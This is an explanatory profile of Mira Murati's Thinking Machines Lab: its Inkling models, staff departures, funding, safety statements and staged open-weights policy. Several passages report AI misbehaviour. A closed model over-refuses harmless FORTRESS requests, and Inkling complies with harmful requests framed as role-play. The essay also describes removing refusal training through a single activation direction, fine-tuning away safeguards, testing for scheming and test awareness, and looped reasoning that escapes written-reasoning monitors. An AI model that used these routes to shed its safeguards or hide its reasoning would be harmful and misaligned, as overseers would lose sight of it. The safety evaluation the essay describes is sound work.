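| PostTrainBench v1.2 | 31.9 | 30.5 | 31.5 | 36.8 | – |
| Terminal Bench Science v0.1 | 5.7 | 12.9 | 8.1 | 4.8 | 1.9 |

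Inkling 2 Small beats Meta's Muse Spark Open on every test they share. It splits the six tests evenly with Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. DeepSeek's model, also Chinese, beats Inkling 2 Small on four of the five tests they share, and the name "Flash" suggests that it is not DeepSeek's largest model.

Newer Chinese models are further ahead. The same announcement reports a test of 69 tasks in which models had ten hours to speed up the low-level programs that run on AI chips. Inkling 2 Small solved 54.25 tasks on average over four attempts. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 60.5, and OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra solved 63. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best model with downloadable weights at the start of December 2026, and that Amazon's Ergo was the best American one.

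When Inkling came out, Fortune (2026) suggested that Murati's company could fill a gap in the United States, which people in the industry thought was falling behind China in open models. By December the company had become a serious contender in the United States, but not the leader.

Thinking Machines Lab may have a better claim to lead among small models. Inkling 2 Mini, released on 20 November, can run on a laptop. It has about 26 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026). The model passes each token through its middle layers three times, which gives it some of the benefit of a deeper network without the extra memory. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) reports that it solved 48.2% of the tasks in DeepSWE, more than any other open-weights model with under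 100 billion parameters.

### The co-founders who left

Within a year of its launch, Thinking Machines Lab was losing researchers to rivals, a problem Murati had worried about at OpenAI in November 2023. Tulloch went to Meta in late 2025. Zoph and Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026, along with another researcher, Sam Schoenholz.

The two companies described Zoph's exit differently. Murati announced that Thinking Machines Lab had parted ways with him, which implied that the company had made the decision. Within the hour, OpenAI announced that it had rehired him, and its head of applications, Fidji Simo, wrote that the move had been in preparation for several weeks, which suggested that he had chosen to leave. Both accounts could be true if Murati ended his employment after learning that he was about to go. The Next Web reports that he left in the middle of an all-hands meeting. He has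 since moved to Google.

Weng stepped down in July 2026 because of her health, and OpenAI hired her two days later. Of the six co-founders, only Murati and Schulman were still at Thinking Machines Lab. About a third of the early team had left by May, according to a Business Insider report relayed in Realiteti's *Mira Murati drejt një tjetër suksesi* (2026). Tulloch, who had gone to Meta, was leaving that company too by September, when Albergotti (2026) reported in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that he had delayed his exit until Meta launched its new open models and its assistant, Muse.

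Thinking Machines Lab lost four of its six co-founders in under two years. That looks bad for any chief executive, and worse for Murati because her investors were paying largely for the team. But rivals were offering AI researchers enormous sums, and the lab kept working. After Zoph left, Murati put Soumith Chintala, a co-creator of the widely used machine-learning software PyTorch, in charge of the technical side, and the lab has released all of its Inkling models since then.

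### The search for more money

The company probably lost a funding round because of the departures. In late 2025 it was seeking up to $5 billion at a valuation of at least $50 billion, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab reportedly seeks up to 5 billion dollars*. The talks failed, partly because staff had left, according to The Next Web.

In March 2026, Nvidia invested in Thinking Machines Lab, which called the investment "significant" but did not disclose the amount (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026). The company also agreed to deploy at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's next-generation systems, starting in early 2027. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and computing on that scale costs far more than the company had raised.

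By September 2026 Thinking Machines Lab was negotiating to raise $5 billion to $6 billion at a valuation of at least $40 billion before the investment. The venture capital firm Accel would lead the round, and Nvidia would supply about half the money. These details came from Andreessen Horowitz, which had been briefing its own investors. On 9 November Realiteti, relaying Business Insider, reported that the company was close to securing $5 billion at a valuation of $40 billion, or about $45 billion including the new money.

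The price is steep, at between 80 and 400 times annualised revenue by The Next Web's calculation. People close to the business put that revenue in the hundreds of millions of dollars, but no outsider has audited the figure. Nvidia's part in the round also makes the price weaker evidence of the company's value, because much of Nvidia's money would come back to it as payment for its own systems. Microsoft had a similar position at OpenAI, and Murati saw in November 2023 how much influence that gave it, although at her own company she has enough votes to overrule the board.

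## What Murati has said about AI risk and regulation, 2022 to 2026

While Murati worked at OpenAI, the company argued that selling access to its models was safer than publishing them. In 2019 it withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared misuse, as Axios recalls. OpenAI later repeated its reasoning for the GPT-3 API to a US government agency, saying that nobody can easily predict how people will use a model, so it "feels inherently safer" to start with an API and "broaden access over time". A company can't adjust access to an open model that turns out to be harmful. These were OpenAI's words, not Murati's, but in 2026 her own company used much the same reasoning and added a final step in which it releases the weights.

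### Regulation, training data and jobs

In February 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, Murati told Time that bad actors could misuse AI and that this raised questions about how to govern the technology globally. She thought it was "not too early" for regulators to get involved, because OpenAI was a small group of people and needed input from well beyond the technology industry. She didn't say what the rules should require.

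She was less convincing in March 2024, when Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal asked what OpenAI had used to train Sora, its video generator. Murati said "publicly available data and licensed data". When Stern asked whether that included YouTube videos, she answered, "I'm actually not sure about that." She later confirmed that OpenAI had licensed material from the stock-image company Shutterstock. Critics found it hard to believe that the chief technology officer didn't know, and thought it no better if she knew and wouldn't say. YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, said the next month that training Sora on the site's videos would be a "clear violation" of its terms, though he didn't know whether OpenAI had done it. Murati's answer also didn't address whether the owners had agreed, which was what people most wanted to know, since a video can be publicly available and still require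 permission to copy.

Murati made her best-known remark about jobs at Dartmouth in June 2024, when she said that some creative jobs might go away, but "maybe they shouldn't have been there in the first place" if what came out of them wasn't very good. Many artists took this as contempt from a company that had trained its models on their work. Murati replied on X that AI would automate tasks like writing online ads or making generic images, much as spreadsheets had changed bookkeeping, and that these tasks differed from creative work of lasting value. Her reply was more careful, and probably true, but it didn't answer the complaint, because many illustrators rely on generic images for income and some develop the skill for better work by making them.

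The same month, Musk called OpenAI's deal to put its chatbot technology into iPhones "creepy spyware". At a dinner the next day, Murati said, "That's his opinion. Obviously I don't think so," as Kopytoff reported in *OpenAI's Mira Murati fires back at Elon Musk* (2024).

### Structural checks

When Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025, the company wrote that scientists' understanding of the most advanced AI systems lagged behind their capabilities. According to VentureBeat's *Mira Murati says her startup Thinking Machines will release new product*, the company promised open science, including technical papers and public specifications of how its models should behave, along with red-teaming and monitoring after release.

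Murati said little in public until the Bloomberg conference of 4 June 2026, where Emily Chang interviewed her. Asked whether she still trusted Altman, Murati sidestepped the question and talked about too few people making the important decisions, at OpenAI and across the industry. According to *Mira Murati steps back into the spotlight, carefully* (2026), she granted that the character of leaders matters, but said that good people make bad calls and well-intentioned organisations drift. She thought people had paid too much attention to virtue and too little to governance.

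Chang also raised job losses, weapons and other risks. The News International reported that Murati rejected predictions of both doom and glory because she thinks people can still shape the outcome. She wished she had pushed for more information, a smoother transition and more transparency in November 2023.

Her own career supports the argument about checks. By her testimony, GPT-4 Turbo got its safety review because she had checked what Altman told her, and a good system wouldn't depend on one executive's suspicion. But OpenAI's board was also a strong check, since it could fire the chief executive, and when it did, Murati helped to reverse the decision. She can fairly reply that the directors used their power badly, but The News International's account mentions no law, regulator or board design that she favours instead. She can outvote the rest of the board at her own company, and her argument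 for checks is a reason to change that.

### Why people should stay involved

In the interview, Murati compared the AI she wants to build to a tandem bike, and contrasted it with systems that advance by themselves and leave civilisation behind. *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, an essay Thinking Machines had published by July 2026, gives the company's full argument.

The essay relies on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that central planning fails because the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among people who can't write it all down. A chef working on a recipe or a shopkeeper rearranging the shelves knows things that aren't in any database, and that knowledge keeps changing. A single central AI would have the same problem as a central planner, however intelligent it was. The company grants two exceptions, chess and mathematics, where AI can advance quickly without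 people because the goal is fixed, can be stated exactly, and involves no hidden knowledge.

Thinking Machines Lab makes the same argument about values. It says a few labs now decide how AI behaves, and each uses its last flagship model to help train the next, so everyone gets the same character. Anyone who took control of a lab would also control that character. The company therefore wants people to train their own values into the weights of models they own. It thinks prompts change only surface behaviour, and that a model would be easy to attack if a prompt could change its core behaviour.

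The company also makes a political argument, which it takes from *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine. The argument is that governments and corporations look after people partly because they depend on people's work, and would lose that reason if AI did most of the valuable work alone.

Competition may push people out anyway. If AI working alone becomes cheaper, a firm that keeps people involved will lose business to one that doesn't, and no single firm gains much by protecting the social contract. The company responds that people and AI together will do better than AI alone, so competition will favour keeping people.

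That may be right for now, but Hayek supports it less than the company thinks. If knowledge is local, that is a reason to have many AIs close to the work, but not much of a reason to have a person there as well, since an AI doing the shopkeeper's job could pick up the same knowledge. Fine-tuning weakens the company's argument further, because a shop that trains a model on its best employee's decisions keeps some of that employee's knowledge in the weights after the employee leaves. The company would say that the knowledge soon goes out of date, but how much that helps its argument depends on how fast the model can learn.

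The essay's main practical example is Toyota, which in 2014 brought craftsmen back onto automated production lines so that people would keep the skills needed to teach the machines. It's a good example, but those machines needed people to teach them. Chess is less encouraging. For some years after computers overtook the best players, a person and a computer together could beat a computer alone, but eventually the person stopped adding much. The company treats chess as a special case, but the same could happen in other fields.

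The company also objects to the usual measure of AI progress, the length of the software tasks a model can finish by itself, because that measure leaves out what people and AI achieve together. But the company offers no general alternative and leaves each organisation to judge for itself, so its central claim is hard to test.

### Staged access to model weights

Anyone who can train their own values into a model can also train out its safeguards. Thinking Machines addressed this problem in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* around the end of July 2026.

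Its case for open weights partly repeats the essay's argument that people who know the work can shape the model, outsiders can inspect and revise its developers' choices, and expertise doesn't become concentrated in a few labs. The case also includes benefits to safety research. Researchers with direct access to weights found that a model's training to refuse harmful requests is shallow, and that they could disable it by removing a single direction in the model's internal activity.

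The case against releasing weights is that attackers get the model too, and nobody can take it back. The company's example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and wrote working attacks on them. Defenders could use such a model to fix flaws first, but attackers could use it on unpatched systems. The company doesn't claim to know which effect would be larger, and concludes that releasing weights indiscriminately isn't safe.

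It proposes to widen access in steps, each time choosing "the most open option the evidence supports".

| Who gets access | What they can do | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A small group of defenders | Send requests to the model | Find and fix weaknesses early |
| Vetted defenders | Fine-tune the model | Build tools that detect and block attacks |
| Vetted safety researchers | Examine the model's internals | Learn how safeguards fail and what the model can do at worst |
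| The public | Use the model under monitoring | Reveal patterns of misuse |
| Everyone | Download the weights | Run and change the model freely |

The order isn't fixed, and a model may never reach the last row. Until it does, the company keeps the kind of control over it that OpenAI had over its models.

Thinking Machines Lab hasn't decided what would stop a release. It lists this among its open questions, along with what evidence should justify the next step and how to measure whether society's defences are ready. It plans to publish a fuller framework with "stop conditions". Without one, staged access is more a cautious habit than a rule. OpenAI's deployment safety board had many faults, but it had an agreed capability threshold, and two companies shared it. Thinking Machines Lab alone would set the standard and decide whether its own model had met it, which is the sort of arrangement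 Murati complained about in June.

The company also hopes to make models that are safer to publish. Some dangerous knowledge, especially in biology, comes from particular documents about protocols and reagents, so a developer could leave them out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) and got a model that did worse on tests of harmful capability while keeping its other abilities. Filtering suits open-weight models unusually well, because a user who removes the refusals finds less of this knowledge in the model. But the company admits that a strong enough model might work out the missing facts. Filtering would presumably help less with hacking, which uses many of the same skills as ordinary programming.

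### How the company tested Inkling

Before publishing Inkling's weights, the company asked whether they would add material risk beyond what existing open-weights models already posed. It tested the model in three ways:

- Its own staff tested what Inkling knew about hacking and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether it could put that knowledge to use. They also tried ordinary misuse, and paired harmful requests with innocent look-alikes across 17 languages in text, images and audio.
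- Four outside organisations got early access. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, and FAR.AI for help with weapons and hacking. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could tell it was under test.
- Staff fine-tuned versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests and repeated the tests on weapons and hacking.

The last test matters most because anyone who downloads the weights can alter the model in the same way. The altered versions gave no new help with weapons or hacking and stayed comparable to other open models.

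Thinking Machines' open model Inkling scores well on refusing dangerous requests, but the company says that refusals are not a durable safeguard in an open model. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) includes results on FORTRESS, a benchmark with both adversarial requests on dangerous subjects and harmless ones. Inkling scored 78.0% on the adversarial part, more than any of the five open-weights models listed beside it, while the closed Claude Fable 5 scored 96.0%. On the harmless part, Inkling scored 95.9% and Fable 5 only 55.1%, which suggests that Fable 5's safety comes partly from refusing too much. Inkling also sometimes complied with harmful requests framed as role-play. The card recommends adding a separate filter, but this won't stop attackers, who can run the model without one.

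The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk. That is probably right, since stronger models were already free to download and withholding this one would have protected hardly anybody. But judging models by the risk they add works much less well as a general standard, because it lets the least cautious developer set the level of acceptable risk for everyone else, and many increases, each too small to count, can add up to a large one.

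The published evidence is also thin. The card gives the company's conclusions about weapons and hacking without the scores behind them. The safety section of Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) is the same text with the name changed, although the smaller model did worse on the adversarial part of FORTRESS, at 71.6%. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) wrote that Inkling's card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American labs, and found "almost nothing of interest" in the training-data documentation. According to the card, the data came from public sources, third parties or synthetic generation. That is about as much as Murati told Stern about Sora, and it's disappointing from a company that promised open science. People can inspect Inkling's weights but can't learn from them whose work was used to train it.

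### Holding back Inkling 2 Small

Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling's weights before the staged-access policy came out, without a period of monitored public use first. When Inkling 2 Small followed in November 2026, the lab said that its planned one-week delay for outside testing complied with the policy.

This model was a bigger step. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gives it 31 points on a general index of ability, 18 more than Inkling-Small, and says releasing its weights would make it the highest-scoring open model from outside China. Waiting for the test results was sensible, because the company could still have changed its mind. But the launch skipped the early steps in the table. Tinker's customers could use and fine-tune the model from the first day, before the outside testing was complete. A week is very little time for defenders to build anything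 or for patterns of misuse to appear. Finishing the safety tests after launch was better than not finishing them, but it left society's defences far too little time to catch up.

Inkling 2 Mini, the laptop model, raises a different worry because its reasoning may be harder to monitor. Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The company acknowledged that Mini's loops, or repeated passes through its middle layers, let it "reason longer without writing its reasoning down", as Constantin reported in *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim* (2026). The effect in this model is probably modest, since the loops raise the weights it uses per token only from 3.4 billion to 5.4 billion. The incentive to use loops is larger, because in the company's tests a version without them needed 140% more computing at run time to match the looped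 one. In this case competition favours a design that gives people less to check, and the company chose it despite wanting to keep people involved, though it was open about the drawback.

Neither Murati nor Thinking Machines Lab appears to have taken a public position on the calls made between July and November 2026 to slow development of the most advanced AI.
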